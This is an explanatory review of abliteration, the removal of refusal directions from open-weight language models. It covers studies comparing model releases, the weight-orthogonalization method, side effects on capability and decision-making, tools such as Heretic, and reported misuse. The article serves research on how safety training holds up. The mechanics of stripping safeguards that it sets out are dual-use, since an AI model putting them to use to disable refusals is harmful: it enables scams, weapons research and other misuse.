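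Young compared direction-based edits, which remove one or more estimated refusal directions, with arbitrary-rank ablation, a fitted edit that estimates no direction. Arbitrary-rank ablation adjusts the matrices that write to the residual stream until harmful prompts produce outputs like those for harmless prompts, while keeping the outputs for harmless prompts nearly the same.

For each model and edit, an automated search tried 100 versions. Young kept the version with the fewest keyword refusals on 100 development prompts, considering only versions whose KL divergence from the original model was within a limit of 0.1. This divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ for the first token of a reply to harmless prompts, and zero means the probabilities are identical. Without the limit, the search could reduce refusals by damaging the model.

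Young then tested the selected models on 972 other harmful prompts. Young compiled 200 of these, all requests for malicious code, and took the other 772 from four public collections. A judge model called WildGuard labelled the replies. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the older and newer model in each pair refused, with the difference in percentage points in brackets. The middle column averages three direction-based edits, or four for the small pair. The differences come from unrounded figures.

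| Release pair | Original models | After direction-based edits | After the fitted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 → 89.9 (+13.1) | 31.3 → 42.1 (+10.7) | 6.1 → 40.4 (+34.4) |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 → 89.3 (+1.0) | 61.4 → 66.1 (+4.7) | 26.6 → 0.6 (−26.0) |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2 → 84.1 (+0.8) | 21.5 → 58.3 (+36.9) | 13.3 → 10.8 (−2.5) |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 (+17.9) | 14.5 → 13.2 (−1.2) | 4.9 → 4.2 (−0.7) |
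| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 → 88.5 (+16.4) | 24.8 → 42.1 (+17.3) | 4.7 → 18.9 (+14.2) |

Compared with the older releases, the newer ones kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal after direction-based edits, and between 26 points less and 34 points more after the fitted edit. None of the four larger pairs had a newer model that kept more refusal than the older one after every edit, so the results do not support a general trend towards greater resistance.

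Some of the increases may come from the original models. In both Qwen pairs and in Mistral Small, the newer original's refusal rate was already 13 to 18 points higher than the older one's. Subtracting this from the difference after direction-based edits leaves almost nothing in the Qwen pairs and −19 points in Mistral Small. Young also calculated the share of prompts refused by each original that its edited version still refused. After direction-based edits, this share was 43.4 points higher for the newer OLMo model. In the other large pairs, the change was between −6.6 and +6.0 points.

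### Why OLMo and Gemma differ

The OLMo pair gives the best evidence that a newer model can resist direction-based edits. The two models refused almost equally often before editing, but afterward the newer one refused more often, by 45.2 points on the public prompts and 4.8 points on the requests for malicious code.

The choice of judge could have affected this result, because WildGuard and the OLMo models come from the same developer. The post-training data for both OLMo models include about 50,000 prompts from the collection used to train WildGuard. But the increase was similar, at 32.3 points, with a judge from another developer.

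The Gemma result depends on the source of the prompts. After direction-based edits, the newer model kept 49.3 points more refusal on the requests for malicious code but 6.8 points less on the public prompts. The average also includes an edit that failed on Gemma-4-31B, which refused 89.3% of prompts before the edit and 90.1% after it. Without that edit, the overall difference changes from +4.7 to −1.1 points. The fitted edit reduced Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate to 0.6%, so the failed edit doesn't show that the model is very resistant.

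### What a second search changes

The search is partly random, and Young ran it only once for each edit of the larger models. To estimate how much the results might vary, Young repeated all ten searches on the pair of small models. Residual refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and as much as 25.2. After the fitted edit, the newer small model kept 14.2 points more refusal than the older one in the first run, but the two were equal in the second.

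From these repeats, Young calculated the standard deviation of a single run:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the change in residual refusal between the two runs of edit $i$, and $n$ is 10. The factor of 2 accounts for the random variation of two runs in each change. The resulting $\sigma$ was 9.2 points. A comparison between an older and a newer model also involves two runs, so its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, or 12.9 points. Young treated a difference as more than run-to-run variation only if it was at least twice that, or 25.9 points. Five of the 16 comparisons for individual edits in the larger pairs met this standard.

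This calculation assumes that refusal rates vary between runs as much for large models as for small ones, and as much at every level of refusal. In practice, a rate near 0% or 100% has less room to vary. When Young allowed for this, the OLMo increase was the only difference between releases, averaged by class of edit, that clearly exceeded the variation. Ten pairs of runs were too few to show which assumption about the variation was better. Running every search on the larger models a second time would resolve much of the uncertainty.

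### Keywords and judges after editing

The search chose edits by their keyword counts, so the results also depend on how well keywords track refusal in edited models. Cohen's kappa measures how often two methods agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the methods agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each method reports a refusal. Keyword matching and WildGuard disagreed on about 8% of full replies from the original models, with a $\kappa$ of 0.73. On replies from the larger edited models, they disagreed on about 28%, and $\kappa$ fell to 0.40. WildGuard and a second judge model still agreed well on the edited models, with a $\kappa$ of 0.82.

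Keyword matching searched only the first 100 tokens of each reply, where its refusal counts matched WildGuard's on average but typically differed by about 7 points, in either direction, for a given model. When applied to whole replies, it found 8.4 points more refusals than WildGuard, mainly because long answers often contained disclaimers after the first 100 tokens. Young had expected keyword matching to undercount refusals.

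Nobody labelled these replies by hand, so the study cannot show which method was right. Agreement between two judge models is limited evidence because they may make the same mistakes. Young cites an earlier comparison with human labels, in which WildGuard reached a $\kappa$ of 0.61 and keyword matching reached 0.37. The models in that comparison had not been abliterated, and no one has validated WildGuard on abliterated models.

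### Capability and the limits of the search

Young also tested the edited models on knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming. Across the 42 main edited models, changes in the average score on five benchmarks ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. Over-refusal on 350 harmless prompts fell significantly in all but one, the failed edit of Gemma-4-31B.

The limit on first-token divergence did not reliably prevent capability losses. Across 56 modified models, that divergence had almost no correlation with the change in capability (−0.03). Young also measured divergence over whole replies that the original model had written to harmless prompts:

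$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p_{\text{orig}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{mod}}(y_t)\big]$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and each probability is conditional on the prompt and all earlier tokens. $D$ is high when the edited model gives a low probability to the original model's output. $D$ had a correlation of −0.48 with the change in capability, so models that differed more from the original tended to lose more capability.

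Young tested eight altered models that other people had already published, and four of them refused less than any of the main versions Young had made from the same original. A public version of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7% of prompts, while Young's lowest result was 10.8%. For Qwen3.8-27B, the public version refused 1.4% and Young's lowest result was 14.0%. These public models differed more from the originals than Young's did, but their average capability had changed by no more than a point. Olmo-3.1-32B therefore resisted the direction-based edits that a limited search could find, but it did not resist removal in general.

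### Does safety training explain resistance?

Young's largest models have about 32 billion parameters. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied a direction-based edit to 24 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters, in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*. The researchers, who work for a security company, wanted models that would help with offensive cybersecurity but still refuse other harmful requests, so they took the direction from cybersecurity prompts alone.

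Model size did not predict how much refusal fell. It fell by up to 22.8 points in Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, but not at all in Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion. It fell by 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B and 1.4 points in Qwen3-14B. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed in any model.

Hadetskyi and colleagues conclude that the type of safety training is the strongest predictor. The median fall was about 30 points in models trained mainly with DPO, while they report only 5 to 8 points for models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The evidence is weak because all the GRPO models belong to the Qwen3 family, and the 8B and 14B versions are well outside the reported range. Each developer also tends to use its own training method, so other differences between developers could explain the pattern.

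Some of the models that Hadetskyi and colleagues call resistant may resist only their particular edit. Their edit hardly changed refusal in a Mistral Small model, but Young's direction-based edits reduced it from 73.6% to an average of 13.2% in a closely related version. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other methods work on Mistral-Large. They compared harmful requests with harmless ones on the same technical subjects, and Petrov could not find a working direction using similarly matched prompts. They also changed at most 30% of the layers and counted refusals only by keywords.

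Removal can also work better on some topics than on others. On the researchers' own prompts, Kimi K2's refusal of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%, but it still refused 44% to 100% of requests in other categories. On public benchmarks, its refusal of cybercrime requests fell only from 88% to 51%. Across all 24 models, the edit reduced refusal of misinformation requests by 22.3 percentage points and of cybercrime requests by only 15.5, even though the direction came from cybersecurity prompts.

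Agnihotri and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly by comparing versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, pretrained on different safety data. The data included filtered text, unsafe passages rewritten as educational material, tags marking harmful content and examples of refusals. The edit reduced refusals least in the version trained on all of these. The version trained only on filtered and rewritten text had the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts before the edit, but accepted many of them afterwards. They conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the refusal signal and makes it harder to remove.

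Their edit may not have been a good test of this. As the paper describes it, the researchers subtracted each group's own average from its activations, then looked for the direction along which the activations varied most. The subtraction makes the averages for harmful and harmless prompts both zero, which removes the difference that Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction. The resulting direction describes variation within each group and may have little to do with refusal. This could also be why the edit had no effect on a Qwen3 model, whereas Hadetskyi and colleagues greatly reduced refusal in Qwen3-8B.

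### Other explanations for resistance

Young suggests that the newer OLMo model may have learned from refusals with more varied openings. Labunets found that such variety made removing a single direction less effective in a small OLMo 2 model. Young did not test whether this applies to the larger models.

Architecture could also matter. The Gemma and OLMo models in the study rescale each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which can restore part of an erased direction. Young corrected one of the direction-based edits for this, and residual refusal fell by a further 4.2 points in Gemma-2-27B, 19.9 in Gemma-4-31B, 3.1 in the older OLMo model and 7.5 in the newer one. The newer OLMo model's residual refusal was still 57.0 points higher than the older one's, down from 61.4, so rescaling explains little of the OLMo result. The correction also lowered the average capability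 score by 21.4 points in Gemma-4-31B and 8.1 in OLMo-2-32B.

Later layers may also compensate for an edit, an effect called self-repair. Young cites a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, who disabled components of a language model and found that later layers partly compensated. If an edit stops every block from writing along the refusal direction, self-repair has to use other directions. Young's direction-based edits were stronger in some layers than in others, so later layers may also have written along the refusal direction again. Young's study did not test for either effect.

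The edit of Gemma-4-31B may have failed because the direction was poorly estimated. Every version the search tried with a divergence under 3, thirty times the limit, still had a keyword refusal rate of at least 98%. Researchers have attributed similar failures in Gemma 3 to a few activation coordinates with very large values, which can dominate the difference between two averages. Suppose refusal depends on the direction $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, but the measured difference is $(30, 3, 4)$ because of a large, irrelevant first coordinate. The cosine between the two is about 0.16, so ablating the measured direction removes less than 3% of the refusal signal. However, Young found outliers in both Gemma models, so outliers alone do not explain why the edit failed only on the newer one.

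The fitted edit worked much better than the direction-based edits on the newer Gemma and OLMo models, as expected if refusal occupied more dimensions in them. But it can also make larger changes to each matrix and does not need an estimated direction, so it could overcome several of these problems. Its better results therefore don't show which explanation is right.

### Models that reason before they answer

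Young disabled reasoning in all the models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, whose chat templates support it. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its final answer, and what it writes there may lead it to refuse. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi studied this in four models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. In all four models, answers from the same chain varied less than all 25 answers to the prompt, so the chain affects whether the model refuses.

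For prompts that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B sometimes refused and sometimes answered, its first sentence often decided the outcome. On a question about identity theft, its average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 when it began by treating the question as a problem to work out, and 0 when it began by noting that someone was asking the question. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, settled on an outcome more gradually.

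Yamaguchi and colleagues also ablated a refusal direction in these models. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all four, but less reliably than in chat models without reasoning, and scores on reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5–30% in relative terms. Refusal in these models seems harder to separate from other abilities.

Yang and colleagues separated the effect of the direction from that of the written reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. When they steered the model away from refusal but kept its original reasoning, it complied with up to 39% of the requests, or up to 43% with a direction taken from the end of the reasoning. It complied with 70% when they steered it with the reasoning removed, and with 94% when they steered it while it wrote new reasoning. When they gave it that new reasoning without steering, it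 complied with 48%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more resistant to changes in their activations, but their results support this only when the original reasoning stays in place. An abliterated model writes its reasoning with the edit already in effect, as in the condition with 94% compliance. They also steered by subtracting a vector and tested only one model, which has no documented safety training of its own, so their result may not hold for models such as GPT-OSS-20B.

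### Mixture-of-experts models

GPT-OSS-20B and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models. Most or all of their layers have many smaller networks, called experts, instead of a single MLP block, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Refusal might therefore depend on which experts the router chooses, as well as on a direction in the residual stream.

Hadetskyi and colleagues report that mixture-of-experts models lost less refusal on average than other models, and suggest that experts outside the affected pathways can partly compensate for an edit. But the two types of model overlapped considerably, and Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the largest models in the study, were in the most susceptible group.

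Routing seems to depend more on the subject of a request than on whether the model refuses it. *RARE* (2026) finds that routing differs much less between a refusal and a compliant reply to the same harmful request than between refusals of different requests. Routing also stays nearly the same when the researchers change translation and coding requests to induce a refusal.

*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) looks for "safety experts", which the router chooses more often for harmful prompts. In a model that the paper calls OSS, a few experts seemed to fit, but the pattern largely disappeared when the researchers counted every expert chosen for each token. OSS was the only model in which directions associated with these experts steered refusal significantly better than randomly selected ones.

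These findings don't rule out a shared refusal direction, because all the experts add their outputs to the same residual stream. But each expert has its own output matrix, so a weight edit that misses some experts could remove refusal only partly.

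## What else changes in an abliterated model?

An abliterated model uses its edited weights for every prompt, and most prompts have nothing to do with harm. Arditi and colleagues wrote that their edited model "retains its original capabilities but no longer refuses harmful instructions". Abliterated models do often score nearly as well as the originals on standard benchmarks. But some edits have seriously damaged performance, especially in mathematics, and early evidence suggests that a model's judgment can shift even on tasks it never refused.

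### What the edit does to harmless prompts

Arditi and colleagues made the erasure permanent with a method called weight orthogonalization. It changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream, chiefly the embedding matrix and the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks, so that none of them can write along the refusal direction. Each matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top W$$

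When a block multiplies a vector $\mathbf{u}$ by the edited matrix, the output is

$$W'\mathbf{u} = W\mathbf{u} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top W\mathbf{u})$$

Each edited block outputs its original output minus the component along the refusal direction. If the original output has no component along that direction, the edit doesn't change it. Arditi and colleagues found projections close to zero for most of their harmless prompts, so side effects on such prompts should be small. The edit also removes only one dimension out of thousands, but researchers choose that dimension because it has a large effect on behaviour, so the consequences may not be small.

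Ablation also changes the activations of harmless prompts whenever their projection onto the refusal direction isn't zero. In the earlier two-dimensional example, it moved the harmless average from $(1, 1)$ to $(0.16, -0.12)$, which is about a seventh of the original length. A real activation has thousands of other dimensions and would normally lose a much smaller share of its length. Young cites a severe case from *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, in which ordinary ablation made RWKV, a recurrent language model, produce nonsense, while an affine edit left its text coherent.

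Some later forms of abliteration try to protect harmless prompts by first removing the refusal direction's component along the average harmless activation. This can weaken the edit. In the example, the refusal vector $(3, 4)$ has a component of $(3.5, 3.5)$ along the harmless average, and removing it leaves $(-0.5, 0.5)$. Ablating along this remainder doesn't move the harmless average, but moves the harmful average only from $(4, 5)$ to $(4.5, 4.5)$, so the two averages remain far apart.

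### Benchmarks before and after the 2024 edit

Arditi and colleagues gave the original and edited models several common tests, including MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science questions), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite a false but popular answer). The table shows how many percentage points the largest model in each family gained or lost.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
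|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Llama-3 70B scored 79.9 on MMLU before the edit and 79.8 after it. Across MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, seven of the 15 scores rose and eight fell, about what one would expect from chance. Arditi and colleagues report that the edited models' scores stayed within 99% confidence intervals of the originals, except in Qwen 7B and Yi 34B.

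TruthfulQA scores fell in all five models. If gains and losses were equally likely, this would happen about 3% of the time. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test includes categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning away a model's safeguards lowered its TruthfulQA score, so weakening refusal by any method may have this effect. The similarity in subjects doesn't explain why scores fell rather than rose. Perhaps safety training also teaches models to reject false or prejudiced claims, and removing the refusal direction makes them less likely to do so.

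These tests may miss some changes that appear in conversation. Arditi and colleagues ran them without a chat template, following the practice of a public leaderboard. But people normally use chat models with a template, and the refusal direction comes from activations at template tokens.

The researchers also measured cross-entropy loss on ordinary text and on text that each model had written. This loss is higher when a model gives a lower probability to the words that actually follow. The results suggested that directional ablation disturbs a model less than methods that add or subtract a vector. The researchers used several measures of coherence because they considered each one flawed in some way.

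### Damage depends on the edit and the model

In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young ran abliteration software on 16 chat models with about 7 to 15 billion parameters. Only three have benchmark scores from both before and after editing. Young edited each of these with three methods and tested the edited versions on MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The table gives the range of score changes across the three methods, in percentage points.

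| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | −0.49 to −0.01 | −4.47 to −0.23 | −0.22 to +0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.76 to −0.28 | −0.91 to −0.15 | −0.16 to +0.08 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −1.56 to −0.03 | −18.81 to +1.51 | −1.54 to −0.16 |

Most of these changes are small enough to be noise, since a single GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The exception is Yi-1.5-9B, whose GSM8K score fell from 70.89% to 52.08% after one edit but was 72.40% after another.

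Mathematics may be especially sensitive because an error in one step can spoil the final answer. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right with the same probability $p$, its score is $p^5$. The original Yi score corresponds to $p = 0.934$ and the lower score to $p = 0.878$, so an increase in the error rate per step from about 7% to 12% would produce the whole loss.

Young suggests that the parts of a model responsible for mathematical reasoning may overlap with those responsible for refusal. But two of the three edits left Yi's mathematics nearly intact, so any overlap is not large enough for every edit to destroy both. Young's main results include refusal rates for only one method, so those two edits may have done less damage only because they removed less refusal. A fair comparison would measure the loss of capability at equal rates of refusal, as Young recommends for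 future work.

The usual check for damage, first-token KL divergence on harmless prompts, also failed to predict the loss in GSM8K scores. For one of the methods, Young measured a divergence of 0.043 in DeepSeek, 0.248 in Yi and 0.317 in Mistral, while their GSM8K scores fell by 4.47, 18.81 and 0.15 points respectively. Mistral had the largest divergence but the smallest loss. A first token may be almost unaffected even when errors accumulate later in a solution.

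Across eight models, those with higher divergence also tended to keep more refusal, with a correlation of 0.87. Qwen2.5-7B had a divergence of 1.646 and still refused 42 of 100 harmful prompts, while DeepSeek refused only 16. Changing a model more therefore didn't reliably remove more refusal, and on some models the edit disturbed harmless behaviour but left much of the refusal in place.

In Young's later study of older and newer releases, most models lost little capability on average, but one edit lowered OLMo-2-32B's score on a set of programming problems by 13.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues found larger losses in reasoning models. An edit may therefore have little effect on capability, but a user can't assume it will.

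### Willingness and ability

Benchmarks such as GSM8K measure harmless skills, so they don't show whether an abliterated model can carry out the harmful requests it no longer refuses. Abliteration doesn't teach a model anything new, so it should mainly expose abilities the model already had. Epifantsev and colleagues saw a sign of this. When they removed the refusal direction from multiple-choice prompts about hazardous knowledge, the answer probabilities hardly changed.

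In the David and Gervais study that Young cites, unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47, while the score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. That gain may not reflect greater skill, because a model can score higher by attempting tasks it used to decline.

Young also cites Carleo and colleagues, who studied abliterated models for programming. The models did not refuse requests to insert security flaws into code, but their size limited how often they succeeded. This implies that removing refusal matters more in a more capable model, because a larger model may complete difficult requests that a small one would try and fail to carry out.

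Nikolić and colleagues measured more directly how much jailbreaks reduce accuracy. They used models that had learned to refuse harmless subjects, so they could mark the answers without asking for anything dangerous. According to Young, jailbreaking these models cut accuracy by as much as 92%. This figure doesn't apply to abliteration, but researchers could test abliteration in the same way by teaching a model to refuse mathematics, removing the refusal, and checking whether the model solves the problems as well as it did before.

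Ordinary tests with harmful requests give only a rough idea of a model's competence. In Young's later study, about two thirds of the replies that the judge did not label as refusals reached the 512-token limit. A classifier can detect whether the beginning of such a reply is harmful, but not whether the model would have finished the task correctly.

### What survives the edit, and which harmless refusals disappear

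An abliterated model may answer a harmful request and still add a warning. In the 2025 comparison, Young checked 900 replies for refusals using two methods. Keyword matching classified 72.2% as non-refusals, while a model trained to recognise refusals classified 95.7% that way. Most of the disagreement came from replies that answered the question but kept safety language or a disclaimer.

Young later found the same pattern in eight abliterated models published by other people. Keyword matching flagged 22.9% of their full replies to harmful prompts as refusals, while the judge model WildGuard flagged 6.4%. In the models Young edited, the excess came from replies that reached the 512-token limit, where the refusal rate from keyword matching was 17.7 percentage points higher than WildGuard's. Young also cites Wuhrmann and colleagues, whose work on language models for criminal courts likewise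 found that disclaimers persist after abliteration.

One possible reason is that the edit targets a signal the model forms before it begins its reply. Once the model has started to answer, a warning may just be a common way to continue text on a dangerous subject. Some people who remove refusal may find these warnings a nuisance, but the warnings offer little protection if the answer still includes the useful part.

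Biases can also survive abliteration. Ko, in another study that Young cites, found that it removed refusals but left a bias about Taiwan that depended on the script the text was written in. Removing the refusal direction can stop a model from declining political questions, but its answers still draw on what it learned in training, including any slant in the material. An "uncensored" model is therefore not necessarily impartial.

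By contrast, over-refusal usually falls, as it did in 41 of the 42 models that Young edited. Most of the harmless prompts in that test came from XSTest, a set designed to detect over-refusal. Many users would welcome this change, but it shows that the edit suppresses mistaken refusals along with justified ones. We would expect this if the direction reflects an upcoming refusal more than the harmfulness of the request.

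Abliteration doesn't remove every kind of refusal. The models that Joad and colleagues tested still refused many incomplete or unanswerable requests after their safety direction was removed. Users may want to keep these refusals, since a model that tries to answer an unanswerable question may make something up.

### Decisions that involve no refusal

Arditi and colleagues reported that, in preliminary experiments, their edit didn't seem to change a model's chat personality or its behaviour outside refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), a draft by an independent researcher, tested whether abliteration affects decisions under uncertainty. It compared the original and abliterated versions of two mixture-of-experts models, one based on Gemma 4 26B and the other on Qwen3 30B. The same publisher made both abliterated versions.

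Each model was given the role of research director at an investment fund. The models all read the same analysts' briefs and debate about a company, then predicted whether its share price would rise or fall. Fafuła used 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks in 2026 and asked for every decision five times, which gave 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total. Weekly share prices are very hard to predict, so a consistent difference between two versions of a model probably reflects a tendency to predict one direction rather than greater skill.

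The unedited models did not refuse any of their 10,800 decisions, so Fafuła treats any difference between the versions as a side effect. The table shows the abliterated model's result minus the original's in each family. The rows on wording refer to the sentences the models had to write criticising their own decisions.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
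| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt, per 100 words | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Concessions such as "although", per 100 words | +1.39 | +1.00 |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |

Fafuła calculated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole weeks, because decisions made in the same week share much of the same market news. The 95% interval for the increase in optimism was 8.5 to 16.0 points in Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 in Qwen. A rising market can't explain the difference, because both versions of each model received the same information. The abliterated models were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points in Gemma and 10.3 in Qwen.

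The abliterated models' greater optimism did not improve their investment results. Among large companies, the abliterated Gemma's predictions produced an average weekly gain of 0.57% in rising markets and a loss of 0.61% in falling ones. The original Gemma's results were close to zero in both. Betting more often on higher prices makes money when prices rise and loses it when they fall.

Only the increase in optimism confirmed a prediction that Fafuła had registered in advance. Fafuła had also predicted that abliteration would make very low confidence less common, but it almost never occurred in any of the models. The result for doubt is exploratory because the list of words used to measure it was fixed only after the experiment. The result for length is also exploratory.

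The changes in confidence went in opposite directions and also differed greatly in size. Gemma's average confidence fell by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Its answers were no less consistent, however. In all four models, repeated decisions about the same company in the same week agreed at least 91% of the time. Gemma's stated confidence was therefore a poor guide to how consistently it made the same choice.

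A general loss of ability doesn't seem to explain these differences. The two Qwen versions followed the formatting instructions equally well but differed in optimism, confidence and wording. The abliterated Gemma was slightly less specific about what would change its decision, naming a concrete price or level in 85% of cases, compared with 95% for the original.

The changes may still be related to refusal. A prompt can produce a weak signal along the refusal direction without causing a refusal. If the direction also carries some general caution, removing it could make a model more optimistic and less likely to express doubt. Fafuła argues that abliteration does not simply loosen a model's restraint, because that should have increased confidence in both families. This argument depends on Gemma's small decrease in confidence. A better test would be to measure the original models' activations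 along the refusal direction while they make these decisions.

The experiment also has no control with a random direction removed from the same models, so it can't show whether the optimism comes from removing the refusal direction in particular or from any edit of similar size. The publisher has not fully disclosed how it made the abliterated versions, so they may differ from the originals in other ways.

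Some apparent side effects of abliteration may come from the model's packaging, such as its chat template or compression. The abliterated Gemma that Fafuła tested came with an outdated chat template that garbled the system prompt, so Fafuła discarded its results and repeated the whole run with the correct template. An earlier pilot, which compared versions compressed by different methods, suggested that abliteration removes low-confidence decisions. With uncompressed models, such decisions became more common in Gemma after abliteration.

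The large number of decisions makes the estimates precise for these two pairs, but two families provide little evidence about other abliterated models. If abliteration were equally likely to make a family more or less optimistic, both would show the predicted increase a quarter of the time. Both pairs also come from one publisher, and Fafuła tested them in one language, in one role and on one task. The shift might reflect a general tendency to be positive or agreeable and have little to do with financial judgment.

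Two model families are enough to show that abliteration can have opposite side effects in different models, as it did with confidence. Testing one abliterated model therefore can't establish how another will behave.

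## Who makes abliterated models, and what has followed for open-weight release?

Independent developers appear to make most of the publicly available abliterated models, and they usually publish them on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Researchers, security firms and at least one startup make them too. In 2024, making one required understanding the method and working with code, but by 2026 software could do nearly all of the work.

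### From a forum post to automated tools

Arditi and colleagues described their results in the forum post of April 2024. On 13 June, four days before the full paper came out, Labonne (2024) published *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, a tutorial that explained the technique to other developers, credited the post and shared code. Labonne acknowledged that refusal is important for preventing misuse, but objected that it made Meta's Llama 3 chat models less flexible.

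The word "abliteration" combines "ablation" and "obliteration", as Hadley explains in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). Users often credit it to a developer known online as FailSpy, but this is unconfirmed. Labonne's article shows only that the word was in use by June 2024.

Automated tools came later, and the best known is Heretic, which the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released in 2025. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, it can remove a model's refusals in as little as a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of the security company Alice, told NPR that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. The work does now require less skill, although a laptop at that price could handle only small models,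 and Alice sells protection against this kind of risk.

Orr (2026) reports in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* that Alice also tested Heretic itself, using it to edit six models and then giving them 110 harmful requests. The edited models complied with 96–100% of the requests. Nemotron refused every request before the edit and none afterwards. Orr concludes that the strength of a model's safety training does not affect how well it resists abliteration.

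Six models are too few to support that conclusion. Young's automated searches often left much more refusal, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable because Young used different models, requests and scoring.

Because of automation, edited copies also appear sooner after a model's release. Weidmann claims to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times.

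Since 2024, automated tools have mainly increased the number of people who can make abliterated models, and therefore the range of models that have an edited version. The tools have made less difference to people who only want to use such a model, because once a skilled developer has uploaded one, anyone can download it without knowing how the edit works.

### How many there are

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models when NPR checked in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. NPR also cites research by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a consortium that the US Department of Homeland Security supports. NCITE found that abliterated models on the site outnumber those that have lost their safeguards in other ways, such as fine-tuning.

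Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models and had downloaded these models 13 million times. If most of the 3,500 are on Hugging Face, Heretic accounts for roughly half of the abliterated models there. The average is about 3,700 downloads per model, but a few popular models probably account for a large share of the total.

The 6,000 listings may represent far fewer separate edits, because developers often upload several compressed copies of the same edited model. Download counts include repeat downloads by the same person and downloads by automated systems. The total number of open-weight models has also grown since 2024, so part of the tenfold increase may reflect a larger supply of models to edit. Weidmann, who supplied some of the figures, wrote the tool and has an interest in its popularity.

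### What people do with them

The availability of abliterated models is much easier to measure than their use. People can run these models offline on their own computers, where the original developer can't see their requests, so investigators learn about misuse mainly when somebody talks about it or police seize a device.

NPR found several accounts on X that said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography. On a cybercrime forum, it found a user recommending Heretic to someone who wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls. It also reported that the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, had found a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building, though that model may have been altered by a method other than abliteration. These are users' own claims and recommendations, so they show interest in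 misuse but not how often it happens or whether the models gave useful help.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, also covers more than abliteration, since it includes models that developers made by fine-tuning or merging existing ones. It cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly run malicious services on uncensored models. To find uncensored models among the huge number on Hugging Face, the researchers traced how models and training data relate to one another, which suggests that counting models with "abliterated" in the name would miss many of them.

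Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley directs, has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people got practical help from AI, linked to more than 70 deaths. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools, and Hadley does not attribute any of them to an abliterated model. NPR also notes that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards intact to plan mass violence. Hadley argues that court cases reflect conduct from months or years earlier, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence about current use. The lack of cases also means that claims of widespread harm from abliterated models are unsupported.

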